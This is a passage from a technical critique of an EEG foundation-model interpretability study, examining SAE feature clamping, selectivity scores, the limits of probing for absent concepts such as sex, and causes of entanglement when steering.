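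The EEG study took its idea of selectivity partly from *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020). They examined BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They removed the directions from which a linear classifier could read a grammatical property, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Like the EEG study, they used a random baseline, in this case removing the same number of random directions.

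Removing syntactic dependencies, the labels for how words in a sentence relate to each other, cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. This drop doesn't show that BERT depends heavily on them, because the removal took out 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing 738 random directions cut accuracy to 12.3%. Only about five percentage points of the drop were specific to dependencies. Removing detailed parts of speech, which took out 585 directions, also cut accuracy to 12.3%, but far more of that drop was specific to the concept, since removing 585 random directions cut accuracy only to 56.5%.

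### What the random baseline can miss

The decision rule uses only the average Δ of the random orders, although their spread matters too. In the weak example, the ranked order had a Δ of about 0.27 and the random orders averaged 0.25. The ranked order would beat every random order if they ranged from 0.24 to 0.26, but it would fall well within their range if they ran from 0.20 to 0.30.

*Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) measured how well language models judged whether one sentence follows from another after an intervention that removed random directions or kept only a few. Results varied so much that the paper warns against relying on a single random baseline. A model could do as well with only three random directions kept as with its full representation, or it could do much worse. Averaging over many orders, as the EEG study's formula requires, protects against one lucky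 draw, but it doesn't show whether a small excess could be due to chance.

A second problem is that the ranked and random orders may not move the activation equally far, even though they clamp the same number of features at each f. If the features that align best with age are also unusually active, clamping them will change the activation more than clamping random features.

If a larger change damaged both probes equally, the damage would cancel out in Δ. But if the probe for age were more fragile than the probe for disease, a larger change would widen the gap between them and produce a positive excess selectivity, even if the features had no special connection to age.

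Cao and colleagues corrected for this in their alpha experiment by blending the more heavily altered signal back toward the original until both versions were equally distorted. Most of the effect disappeared, but in REVE, removing alpha still had a larger effect than removing the comparison band in all nine tests, 1.81 times as large on average.

A similar control for clamping would use random sets of features that move the activation as far as the ranked ones do. Researchers would still have to decide how to measure distance. When Cao and colleagues instead rescaled the original responses afterward, dividing by the change in the waveform gave a ratio of 1.32, while dividing by the spectral energy removed gave 0.28. The choice of measure therefore changes whether removing alpha appears to have the larger effect.

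### Where the curves end

All the curves in the worked example end at 0.5 because full clamping gives every recording the same activation, and therefore the same probe score. AUROC counts a tie as half a win, so it equals 0.5 when every pair is tied.

That holds only if the researchers clamp all the recordings. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues write that they clamp "a source sample" to the target group's average, but they don't say which recordings they include when they calculate the AUROCs. When they steer abnormal recordings toward normal, they might clamp only the abnormal ones and compare them with unaltered normal ones.

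The off-target curve would then end at a different value. Suppose that a probe for age gives an abnormal adult 0.8, a normal adult 0.9, an abnormal child 0.3 and a normal child 0.2, so its AUROC is 1. Clamping every feature of the two abnormal recordings gives both of them the average score of the normal recordings, 0.55. The adults now have 0.55 and 0.9, and the children have 0.55 and 0.2. The adult scores higher in three of the four adult-child pairs and ties in the other, so the AUROC is 3.5/4 = 0.875. Age would still seem to be detectable after complete clamping because half of the recordings were never clamped.

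The choice of recordings affects Δ more than excess selectivity. The ranked and random curves start at the same point, and they also end at the same point, wherever that is, because both orders have clamped exactly the same features at f = 1. The choice of recordings can still change the curves between those points, and therefore change excess selectivity.

The preprint is also unclear about which features the researchers rank. It says the pool for ranking consists of concept-enriched features, those significantly more active when the concept is present. But it defines f as a share of the whole dictionary, and f can reach 1 only if the pool includes every feature. If the ranked order used only enriched features while the random orders used every feature in the dictionary, a positive score might come from the choice of pool rather than the ranking.

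A target AUROC can fall below 0.5, meaning the probe ranks most pairs backwards. An AUROC of 0.2 is as informative as one of 0.8, because reversing the scores turns one into the other. But by Δ, 0.2 would be a more successful removal than 0.5.

### What the study found

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues plot their excess selectivity scores but list no values for them. Their text gives these verdicts as examples:

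| Target concept | Encoder and layer | Off-target concept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormality | SleepFM, layers 2 and 3 | Age | Steerable |
| Age | SleepFM, layers 2 and 3 | Abnormality | Steerable |
| Anti-seizure medication | LaBraM, layer 12 | Abnormality | Steerable |
| Abnormality | REVE, all representative layers | Age | Encoded but not steerable |
| Psychiatric medication | SleepFM, layer 1 | Abnormality | Both concepts collapse |
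| Age | LaBraM, layer 4 | Abnormality | Both concepts collapse |
| Sex | All three encoders | Abnormality | Weakly encoded |

The two SleepFM results support each other. Age and abnormality are each other's off-target concepts, so the researchers tested this pair in both directions. In layers 2 and 3, they could weaken either concept while sparing the other. They tested no other pair in both directions, because abnormality was the off-target concept for sex and for both kinds of medication.

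It is more surprising that anti-seizure medication was separable from abnormality in LaBraM's last layer, because people usually take these drugs for epilepsy and most of the abnormal recordings in the dataset contain epileptiform discharges. One possible reason, which the researchers don't discuss, is that fine-tuning made abnormality especially robust in that layer, since it feeds the final normal-or-abnormal classification. If most kinds of clamping leave abnormality intact, other concepts can more easily appear steerable independently of it.

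The researchers call the collapse of both the target and off-target concepts a "wrecking ball". It happened with psychiatric medication in SleepFM's first layer and with age in LaBraM's fourth. Medication and age were both strongly encoded before clamping. In each case, the target and off-target AUROCs fell together, which is the "both collapse" pattern from the worked example. Calling these concepts entangled is therefore reasonable, at least for this method. In the abstract, the researchers go further and call it "impossible to suppress one concept without corrupting the other", but they tried only one way of ranking and clamping features.

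The REVE result is harder to interpret. The methods section treats any excess selectivity near zero as a sign of a wrecking ball, but the worked example shows that a score near zero can also mean that neither concept moved until late. The researchers describe abnormality in REVE as encoded but not steerable, and they don't include it among their examples of collapse. We can't tell from this description alone whether removing abnormality from REVE also damages age or whether the clamping fails to remove abnormality.

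Sex was weakly encoded in all three encoders, and the researchers treat it as an implicit negative control, meaning a case where a sound test should find nothing. This control can show whether the score stays low when there is little to remove, but not whether the score correctly identifies entanglement in a strongly encoded concept. To test that, one could build artificial activations in which two readable concepts overlap by a known amount, and see whether excess selectivity falls as the overlap grows.

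The researchers say they tested every combination of encoder, layer and concept. With 37 layers and five concepts, that would be 185 combinations, though they discuss only representative layers for REVE. Among so many scores, some will be positive by chance, which is another reason to want a cutoff and the spread of the random orders.

### One off-target concept at a time

Each classification depends on a single off-target concept. In SleepFM, clamping the age features spared abnormality, but it could have damaged the readings of sex or medication without affecting the score. Such damage is plausible because Mueller and colleagues found that steering one concept in a language model often changed several unrelated ones. Conversely, age in LaBraM's fourth layer might be easy to separate from sex even though it collapses together with abnormality.

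An earlier test, Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), used more off-target concepts. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* to compare SAEs for language models. They trained a probe for each class in a set of labelled texts, such as biographies grouped by profession. They then zeroed the SAE features most relevant to one class and compared the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the others. To choose the features, they multiplied each feature's alignment with the probe by the difference in its average strength between texts inside and outside the class. A feature that is equally active in both groups therefore scores zero, however well it aligns, whereas the EEG study ranks features by alignment alone.

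*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses a compact version of the score:

TPP = drop in the target's accuracy − average drop in the other classes' accuracy

Averaging can hide serious damage to a single concept. If the target drops by 0.40 and three other concepts drop by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.30, the average drop among those three is about 0.12 and TPP is 0.28, which looks fairly selective. Subtracting the worst drop instead gives only 0.10. If the concept that dropped by 0.30 were a disease, 0.10 would be the more useful number to a doctor. An EEG version of the test could report the damage to each off-target concept separately.

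Elazar and colleagues tested for side effects without naming an off-target concept. After removing a grammatical property from BERT's activations, they supplied the correct label for that property and retrained the final stage of the model. If the removal had affected only that property, the label should have restored BERT's accuracy. For detailed parts of speech, accuracy returned to 92.7%, close to the original 94.1%. For dependencies, it recovered only to 73.8%, which suggests that the removal had taken other useful information too. The same check could work on an EEG network. Researchers could remove age, supply the patient's true age to the final layer, retrain that layer and see whether diagnostic accuracy recovers.

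Chanin (2026) tested the reliability of such scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* by running TPP five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. With 50 features removed, the average score was 0.094, and two single runs had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. With 500 features removed, the average was 0.345 and the required difference fell to 0.039.

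Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. With ten features removed, the TPP score had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how closely the SAE's directions matched the true ones. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the scores fell during training when 50 or more features were removed, as if training made the SAEs worse. Karvonen and colleagues had reported the opposite for the same model, with scores that rose on average during training when they removed up to 50 features. The two studies used different layers and SAEs, so their results may not directly contradict each other, but the disagreement makes TPP harder to trust.

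These problems don't necessarily carry over to excess selectivity. It covers the whole range of f rather than a fixed number of features, and the EEG study uses it to compare concepts rather than SAEs. But it also relies on comparing the damage to two probes. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues don't discuss how much their scores change if they retrain the SAE or the probes, so it's hard to know how far to trust a conclusion based on a small difference.

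The need for labels, which they list as a limitation, applies to off-target concepts as well as targets. If clamping the age features also removed signs of drowsiness, and nobody had labelled drowsiness, the score would not reflect that side effect.

Choosing the layer and dictionary size by excess selectivity, as they suggest, would also favor settings that score high by luck, because they would be picking the highest of many noisy scores. They would need to measure the chosen setting again on people whose recordings they hadn't used to choose it.

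## When a concept may be called non-encoded

In the EEG study, sex scored below 0.7 in all three encoders, which puts it in the regime that the abstract calls non-encoded. A low score alone does not show that an encoder lacks a concept. Researchers also have to rule out other layers, other ways of storing the concept and faults in their own measurement. This is harder than showing that the encoder holds the concept, which takes only one probe that can read it in new patients.

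### What an AUROC of 0.7 means

Suppose a probe's scores for men and for women both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the two averages lie d′ standard deviations apart. Pick a random man and a random woman. The difference between their scores is also normally distributed, with an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances of two independent scores add up. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

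AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. An AUROC of 0.7 requires d′/√2 = 0.524, so d′ is 0.74. The table also gives the best accuracy a probe could reach with equal numbers of men and women.

| AUROC | Distance between averages (d′) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 57% |
| 0.7 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 72% |
| 0.9 | 1.81 | 82% |

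Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.5 standard deviations medium and 0.8 large. A concept just under the threshold is therefore weakly encoded for someone who wants to predict it in one patient, but it's far from absent.

It would also be easy to distinguish from chance. The EEG study's test set has about 300 people, of whom about 58% should be male if it resembles the full dataset. A standard approximation then gives a margin of error of about 0.07 around the chance value of 0.5, so any AUROC above 0.57 would be statistically distinguishable from guessing. A concept with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.7 would therefore be detectable but still count as non-encoded.

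The threshold also depends on how much of a recording the probe scores at once. Suppose an AUROC of 0.7 comes from single 60-second windows, and half of the variance within each sex is between windows from the same person. Averaging many windows per person removes that half, which raises d′ from 0.74 to 1.05 and the AUROC to 0.77. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues don't say whether AUROC₀ applies to seconds, windows or whole recordings.

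### Whether an EEG reveals a patient's sex

Neural networks can tell a man's EEG from a woman's, which doctors can't reliably do by eye. Van Putten, Olbrich and Arns (2018), in *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning*, trained a network on recordings from 1,000 healthy adults and tested it on 308 others. It was right 81% of the time. In 100,000 simulations of random guessing, the best accuracy was 63%.

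Their less successful networks reached accuracies of 61–69% with larger filters and 63–74% with fewer layers. If they had tried only the worst of these networks, their result would have been below their own threshold for chance, and they might have concluded that EEGs contain no information about sex.

Later studies support the finding. Bučková, Brunovský and colleagues (2020) tested whether it generalizes in *Predicting Sex From EEG* and reached 83% on 144 people, according to a summary in *Advancing EEG prediction with deep learning and uncertainty estimation*. The latter paper's best network identified the sex of 90.7% of 356 people. For single segments of EEG, its accuracy was 88.0% and its AUROC was 0.947. The formula above predicts an AUROC of 0.95 from that accuracy, so the normal approximation works well here.

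The most relevant test for the EEG study comes from *Sex‐related patterns in the electroencephalogram and their relevance in machine learning classifiers* (Jochmann, Seibel and colleagues, 2023). It used hospital EEGs that neurologists had labelled normal, although more than half of the patients had epilepsy, an affective disorder or headaches. A very small network correctly identified the sex of 78% of 142 new patients, and a vote among 30 larger versions reached 81%. The small network's accuracy fell to 73% when it was scored on single four-second segments instead of on whole patients.

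Some of this information doesn't come from the brain. Jochmann and colleagues found that their network relied most on the moments when the heartbeat leaked into the EEG. After they filtered out signals from the heart and eyes, accuracy fell to 74%. They suspect that anatomy explains part of the remaining accuracy, because the size and shape of the head affect how signals spread to the electrodes.

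Sex is therefore a poor negative control, because a sound test might well detect it if the recordings contain information about it. A random label for each patient would be a better control, since no encoder could have learned it.

Those networks were trained specifically to detect sex, so none of this shows that the three encoders retain it. Tests of EEG encoders trained for other goals provide more direct evidence, but the results are mixed. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) reports scores of 0.571 for LaBraM and 0.599 for REVE when predicting sex in the public MPI-LEMON dataset, not far above guessing. The best of the eight networks with a score reached 0.644.

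Segal, Svechinsky and Fekete (2026) report a higher figure for another EEG network in *STST-JEPA*. They left their pretrained network unchanged and read sex from its activations with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for men and women) of 0.89, in validation rather than a final test. After its last layers were fine-tuned, the same network reached 0.911 on the 2,858-person sex task in *NeuralBench*, a public benchmark (Banville, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2026).

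It is therefore too broad to conclude that EEG encoders don't encode sex. LaBraM and REVE may never have represented it strongly, fine-tuning for abnormality may have weakened it, or sex may be harder to detect in the BrainCapture recordings, which include children and many abnormal EEGs. Training a network from scratch to detect sex in the same recordings would help separate these explanations. If it reached 0.9 while the probes stayed at 0.65, the recordings would contain the information, and the encoders or the probes would be at fault. If it also reached only 0.65, the recordings might contain little information about sex for the encoders to retain.

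### How a probe can miss a concept

**The SAE may have dropped the concept.** The probes for AUROC₀ use activations reconstructed by the SAE, which the researchers checked only for abnormality. An SAE is trained to minimize squared error, and losing a direction along which activations vary only slightly adds little to that error, even if the direction separates men from women well.

Suppose men average 0.1 and women −0.1 along one direction in LaBraM's standardized activations, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each sex. The averages are two standard deviations apart, so a probe on the original activations would reach an AUROC of 0.92. The variance along this direction is 0.1² between the sexes plus 0.1² within them, or 0.02. The 200 standardized numbers have a total variance of 200, so the direction accounts for 0.01% of it. An SAE could lose the direction completely with almost no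 effect on its error, and the AUROC would drop to 0.5.

To check this, one can fit the same kind of probe to the original activations and compare the two scores in the same people. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues already fit such probes to find the concept directions, but they don't report the AUROCs.

**The encoding may be nonlinear.** For example, half of the men might score −1 along some direction, the other half +1, and all the women 0. A linear probe can only rank people in order along this direction, so its AUROC is 0.5. Squaring the scores gives 1 for every man and 0 for every woman, which separates them perfectly. A small neural network with one hidden layer can learn a similar function.

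Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, found information of this kind in LaBraM, REVE and a third network, CBraMod. They used LEACE to remove everything that a linear probe could use to identify individual people. The linear probe then fell to chance in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, but a probe with one hidden layer still recovered part of the information, and a substantial part in REVE. Because the researchers removed the linear part on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how often networks store a concept only nonlinearly. It does show that a linear probe at chance doesn't prove that a concept is absent in LaBraM and REVE, two of the encoders from the EEG study.

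A concept that only a nonlinear probe can decode would not fit neatly into the three regimes. It would be encoded, but the EEG study's method ranks features by a linear concept direction, and no linear direction would represent the concept well.

**The probe may read the wrong layer or average out the signal.** Lin and colleagues probed three networks for chronic stress at eight depths each, and accuracy declined toward chance in the later layers of all three. A probe on the last layer alone could miss what an earlier layer encodes. The EEG study avoided this problem by probing every layer. Probing every layer can also produce false positives, because the best of 22 noisy scores tends to be too high. Choosing the layer on one group of people and reporting its score on another corrects for this. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* does something similar by picking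 the best layer on validation data.

Pooling is a more likely problem for sex. Researchers often average an encoder's activations over time and electrodes before fitting a probe. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) tests larger versions of LaBraM alongside other EEG networks. Across 26 models and 22 tasks, probes had a mean balanced accuracy of 49.6% when the activations were kept separate and 44.7% when they were averaged.

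Averaging across electrodes would be especially harmful if sex shows up as a pattern over the scalp. If men have +1 at one electrode and −1 at another, and women have the reverse, both average to zero. Jochmann and colleagues found evidence for such patterns. Accuracy was still 68% when they shuffled the time points within each segment, which destroyed the waveforms but kept the pattern across electrodes. It fell to 61%, no longer significant, when they shifted each electrode's signal by a random amount of time, which destroyed the pattern but kept the waveforms.

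However, their second result is itself a failed probe. With 142 patients, the margin of error around 61% is about eight points, so we can't conclude that waveforms contain no information about sex. But the result is a good reason to check how the EEG study treats electrodes. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues average SleepFM's activations across them, at least for the spectral decoder. Averaging need not erase the pattern, because the network may already have combined information from several electrodes. Where the encoder keeps electrodes separate, a probe that receives them separately would show whether averaging erases the pattern.

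**There may be too few labels.** A probe has to estimate one weight for each number in the activation, and with few patients these estimates are noisy. The effect is easy to calculate for the simple probe that uses the difference between two average activations. Suppose the groups are equally large, the true distance between them is D standard deviations along one direction, and the activation has p independent numbers with equal variance. With n labelled people in total, the probe's measured distance is approximately

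d′ = D² / √(D² + 4p/n)

The term 4p/n is the noise that the probe picks up from estimating the two averages. For REVE, p is 512. If D is 1, a perfect linear probe would reach an AUROC of 0.76, but a probe with limited data would do worse:

| Labelled people in training | Expected AUROC |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.58 |
| 800 | 0.65 |
| 2,400 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.74 |
| No limit | 0.76 |

The EEG study has about 2,400 people in its training set. In this example, the same concept would move from "non-encoded" to the threshold and then above it as the number of patients grew, without any change in the encoder. Real probes can do better than this simple one by penalizing large weights, which the EEG study does when it looks for concept directions. But the table shows why it is useful to plot a learning curve of the probe's AUROC against the number of training patients. If the AUROC is still rising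 at the largest number, researchers don't yet have enough labels to call the concept absent.

The curve needs confidence intervals based on the number of patients. With 300 test patients, an AUROC of 0.65 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.59 to 0.71, which includes the threshold. Treating the roughly 10,000 test windows as independent would shrink the margin of error from 0.06 to about 0.01 and make the conclusion look much more certain than it is.

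**The whole procedure may be too insensitive.** Researchers can test this by planting a concept. They give a random half of the patients a made-up label, add a small vector to those patients' activations, retrain the SAE on the altered activations, and run the usual probe. They chose the vector's size, so they know how strongly the concept is encoded and can measure how often the procedure finds it. Retraining is necessary because an SAE trained only on the original activations might discard the planted direction. Adding a faint artificial rhythm to the EEGs themselves would also test the encoder.

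If the procedure misses most planted concepts with a true AUROC of 0.75, its failure to detect sex is only weak evidence that sex is not encoded at that strength.

### How a probe can find too much

A more powerful probe is less likely to miss a concept, but it might succeed by learning the labels from its own training data rather than by reading a concept that the network represents in an accessible form.

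Hewitt and Liang proposed the best-known test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes for parts of speech in language models. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could predict the tags only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, and found that popular probes on the language model ELMo had low selectivity. This selectivity is a property of the probe and is unrelated to the EEG study's excess selectivity, which compares the effects of an intervention.

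An EEG version could give each *person* a random label that applies to all of their windows. The researchers would then train the probe on some windows from each person and test it on others. These invented AUROCs show what might happen:

| Probe | Sex | Random label per person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Large neural network | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The large network scores higher than the linear probe at predicting sex, but it does almost as well on random labels, so it may have memorized each person's sex. The linear probe's lower score is better evidence that the activations contain something men have in common.

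This control works only if the same people appear in training and test, because no probe can predict random labels for new people, so every probe scores about 0.5. Testing on new people is the best protection against memorizing, and the EEG study does this. For example, one earlier study reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90 for detecting chronic stress with an EEG network, but some of its test recordings came from people in the training set. When Lin and colleagues tested three EEG networks on new people, the networks scored between 0.43 and 0.50.

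Even on new people, a probe can score above chance by detecting a property that merely correlates with the concept. Suppose 70% of the males in a dataset are adults and 40% of the females are. A probe that detects only age group would rank a random male above a random female 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.6) and give them equal scores 46% of the time. Since a tie counts as half, its AUROC for sex would be 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65. Testing the probe on adults alone would reveal the problem, because its AUROC would fall to 0.5. Correlated labels can also contribute to entanglement.

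More recent work uses checks that go beyond random labels. For example, Mueller and colleagues also tested each concept's probe on the labels of the other concepts in language models. This test would reveal a sex probe that actually detects age, provided that the test data contain the same proportion of adults among men and women.

Lin and colleagues instead remove a suspected shortcut and probe again. When they erased personal identity from activations, probes for conditions that varied within a person, such as resting or doing mental arithmetic, improved by 6 to 12 percentage points. This method won't work for sex, because a person's sex is the same in every recording. Erasing all linear differences between people would also erase any linear trace of sex, so the probe would fail even if it had been using a signal for sex rather than identity.

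For sex, removing the suspected property from the EEG itself makes more sense. Lin and colleagues did this with the spectrum's smooth background, which differs between people. Removing it lowered a probe's accuracy at identifying people by 9 to 19 points in LaBraM and CBraMod, but REVE showed no measurable dependence on it. Removing the heartbeat in the same way would show how much a sex probe relies on it.

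Comparing the encoder with an untrained copy also helps. Banville and colleagues use an untrained, randomly initialized model as the chance level in their benchmark. A stricter version would fit the same probe to the activations of an untrained encoder. If that probe worked equally well, sex would be readable from the representation, but training would not have made it more readable.

### From a failed probe to evidence of absence

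Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should ask how far an interpretation depends on the measurement before they infer anything about a network. For absence, this means that the claim should grow only as the tests do:

| What the researchers have done | What they can claim |
|---|---|
| One linear probe scored low | This probe failed |
| Linear probes scored low at every layer, on original activations and with different kinds of pooling | No tested linear probe reads the concept well |
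| Small nonlinear probes also scored low on new people | No tested reader recovers it well |
| The learning curves have levelled off, and the confidence intervals stay close to 0.5 | More labels of the same kind are unlikely to help these readers much |
| The same readers reliably find planted concepts of a stated strength | No tested reader recovers it with adequate power |

The EEG study's evidence on sex falls between the first two rows, because it covers every layer but only activations that the SAE has reconstructed. This evidence supports describing sex as "weakly readable by these probes", but not as "non-encoded".

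Even the last row should include the smallest AUROC that the test could reliably detect. With about 300 test patients, an encoded concept needs a true AUROC of roughly 0.62 to have a 95% chance of being distinguished from chance. Even if every test in the table suggested that sex was apparently absent, it could still be decodable from the encoders with an AUROC of 0.55, and the researchers would need several times as many patients to detect it.

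## Why steering one encoded concept moves others

When Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues clamped the age features in LaBraM's fourth layer, the network's representation of abnormality collapsed along with its representation of age. Calling age entangled describes this damage but doesn't explain it. At least four causes could produce it, and several can act together:

| Cause | What goes wrong | What would reveal it |
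|---|---|---|
| Correlated labels | The direction found for one concept includes part of another | The side effect disappears when the direction comes from balanced data |
| Overlapping directions | Moving along one concept's direction also moves the activation along another's | The off-target reading shifts in the steered layer itself, in proportion to the overlap |
| A concept spread over many features | Each feature carries a small part of the concept, along with other things | Side effects shrink relative to the target effect when all the features move together |
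| Interaction in later layers | Later layers combine the change with other information | The off-target reading holds steady in the steered layer but changes further on |

### Correlated labels

Suppose that 70% of patients with abnormal EEGs are old, compared with 40% of patients with normal EEGs. Let A be 1 for an abnormal recording and 0 for a normal one, and let B be 1 for an old patient and 0 for a young one. Suppose also that the encoder represents both concepts in the simplest possible way:

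activation = A**a** + B**b** + noise

Here **a** and **b** are the true directions of abnormality and age, and the noise averages to zero in every group. The average activation is then **a** + 0.7**b** for abnormal recordings and 0.4**b** for normal ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives **a** + 0.3**b**. In general,

difference of means for A = **a** + [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] **b**

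where P(B | A) is the share of abnormal recordings that come from old patients. Anyone who steers abnormality with this vector also adds 0.3 of the age direction, even if **a** and **b** are at right angles. In that case the encoder keeps the concepts apart, and the entanglement comes from the way the researcher measured the direction.

The problem is worse when **b** is longer than **a**. If age changes an activation four times as much as disease does, even 0.3**b** is 1.2 times as long as **a**, so the "abnormality" vector contains more age than abnormality.

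Something similar happened in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which built steering vectors from the difference between a model's successes and failures at judging how two sentences relate. On pairs that contradict each other, the models almost always succeeded by answering "contradiction" and failed by answering "entailment", meaning that one sentence follows from the other. The bracket in the formula is therefore close to 1 in size, so the vector must capture a preference for one answer, whether or not it also captures any reasoning.

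Random mistakes in the labels do less harm. If a tenth of the labels in each group are wrong, the difference of means shrinks from **a** to 0.8**a** but still points the same way. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) found that mislabelled examples didn't systematically turn the steering vector in language models, but examples that consistently showed a second behaviour did. An averaging method designed to resist outliers undid part of the damage when the two behaviours were unrelated or opposed. In one case where the behaviours were correlated, the method moved the vector even closer to the unwanted one.

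Balancing the data is a more direct test. From the example's 100 abnormal and 100 normal recordings, a researcher could keep those of 40 old and 30 young patients in each group. The bracketed term is then zero, so the difference of means is **a**. If steering with the new vector still disturbs age, correlated labels can't be the whole explanation. The test requires a label for the off-target concept and patients with every combination of the two labels. If all the abnormal patients were old and all the normal ones young, no balanced sample would exist.

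The correlation could also affect the EEG study through clamping. If 40% of the normal patients are old, the averages used as clamping targets come from a group that is 40% old. Clamping every feature of the abnormal recordings to these averages would change the average activation by −(**a** + 0.3**b**), assuming a perfect SAE. So both the target group and the probe's data need balancing.

### When a probe avoids the problem

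Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues find the concept direction from a probe's weights rather than by subtracting averages. A probe that learns to predict abnormality can learn to discount age, though only under some conditions. Linear discriminant analysis, a simple kind of probe, makes them easy to work out. Its weights, as given in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), are

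**w** = Σ⁻¹ (**μ**₊ − **μ**₋)

The bracket is the difference of means, and Σ is the covariance of the activations, which describes how their numbers vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions along which activations vary a lot, such as the age direction, since both groups include old and young patients.

Suppose that **a** and **b** have length 1 and lie at right angles, that the two groups are equally large, and that the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. Age has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 among abnormal recordings and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 among normal ones, or 0.225 on average. The probe's weight on **b**, relative to its weight on **a**, works out as

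0.3 × σ² / (σ² + 0.225)

With σ = 0.1 this is 0.013, so the probe has almost eliminated age. With σ = 1 it is 0.24, so most of the original 0.3 remains. The patient's age helps the probe predict abnormality only when noise makes abnormality hard to read directly. A probe therefore gives the cleanest directions when both the concept and the one correlated with it are easy to read from the activations.

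It also needs enough examples. *Probing the Probes* (2025) fitted logistic regressions with fewer samples than dimensions, and all 148 concepts it tested were perfectly separable in the training data. Without a penalty on large weights, such a probe approaches the boundary with the widest gap between the groups. A few borderline examples then determine its direction, so the calculation above no longer applies.

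Even a very accurate probe can give a poor direction for steering. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) shows that the best weights for reading a signal depend largely on what they have to cancel out, so they generally don't point along the signal. Suppose abnormality is encoded along **a** = (1, 0) and age along **b** = (0.6, 0.8), which overlap by 0.6. Without noise, the ideal abnormality probe must not respond to age, so its weights lie at a right angle to **b**, along (0.8, −0.6). The ideal age probe must not respond to abnormality, so its weights lie along (0, 1). Adding the abnormality probe's weights to an activation therefore lowers the age reading by 0.6, whereas adding **a** leaves it unchanged.

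The gap between the two directions can be large in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) examined 150 probes on two language models. It multiplied each probe's weights by the covariance to recover the pattern that the probe responds to. The median cosine similarity between weights and pattern was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other, while the similarity between the pattern and the difference of means was 0.99.

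For two-valued labels, however, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proves that the pattern equals the difference of means, so converting weights into a pattern brings back the unwanted 0.3**b**. A difference of means from balanced data avoids both problems in this example. The EEG study ranks SAE features by their alignment with probe weights, so some high-ranking features may help the probe cancel noise rather than carry the concept.

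### Overlapping directions

Steering can have side effects even when the researcher has found the right direction. Suppose an off-target probe with weights **u** reads an activation **h** as **u** · **h**. After steering by α**v**, the reading is

**u** · (**h** + α**v**) = **u** · **h** + α **u** · **v**

The off-target reading therefore shifts by α **u** · **v**. In the made-up encoder, where age and disease overlapped by 0.6, the formula gives the same drop as before, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Overlap is the easiest cause to check because one can calculate the shift before steering and compare it with the actual shift.

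Adding the same α**v** to every recording would not change the EEG study's AUROC, because every off-target reading would move by the same amount and the ranking of patients would stay the same. Clamping can lower the AUROC because it moves recordings by different amounts and so removes differences between them.

Some overlap is unavoidable when a network packs many concepts into few dimensions. Two random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.09 in SleepFM, 0.07 in LaBraM and 0.04 in REVE. But any overlap that matters in the study probably comes from something the concepts share. If chance overlap were the main cause of entanglement, REVE should be the easiest of the three models to steer selectively and SleepFM the hardest, and the results look more like the reverse.

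Steering vectors can also overlap because of how researchers build them. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) examines vectors built from instructions to follow a particular ethical theory, such as Kant's. A Kantian vector may contain something specific to Kant, **k**, plus a generic effect of any such instruction, **g**. The vector for a rival theory would then contain its own specific part, **r**, plus the same **g**. A random vector lacks **g**, so a Kantian vector can easily outperform random controls without being specific to Kant. The rival's vector is a fairer control because it also contains **g**.

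Excess selectivity is measured only against a random baseline. In the EEG study, the directions for abnormality and medication might both include a general difference between healthy people and patients under treatment. Clamping the features for another clinical label as a second baseline would show how much of the effect is specific to the concept.

### Concepts spread over many features

SAEs often split one concept among several features. Suppose ten features each raise the target reading by 0.3, and each also moves an off-target reading by 0.15, some up and some down. Steering one feature moves the off-target reading half as much as the target. Steering all ten raises the target by 3, while the side effects partly cancel. If the side effects have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.15 × √10 = 0.47 in size, or 16% of the target effect.

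If all ten features push the off-target reading the same way, they move it by 1.5, which is still half the target effect. The side effect then comes from overlap between the two concepts as a whole, not from splitting. Comparing one feature with the full set can distinguish these two causes. The EEG study clamps many features together, but as f grows, the set also includes features that barely align with the concept, and these may add side effects without adding much to the target effect.

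### Interaction in later layers

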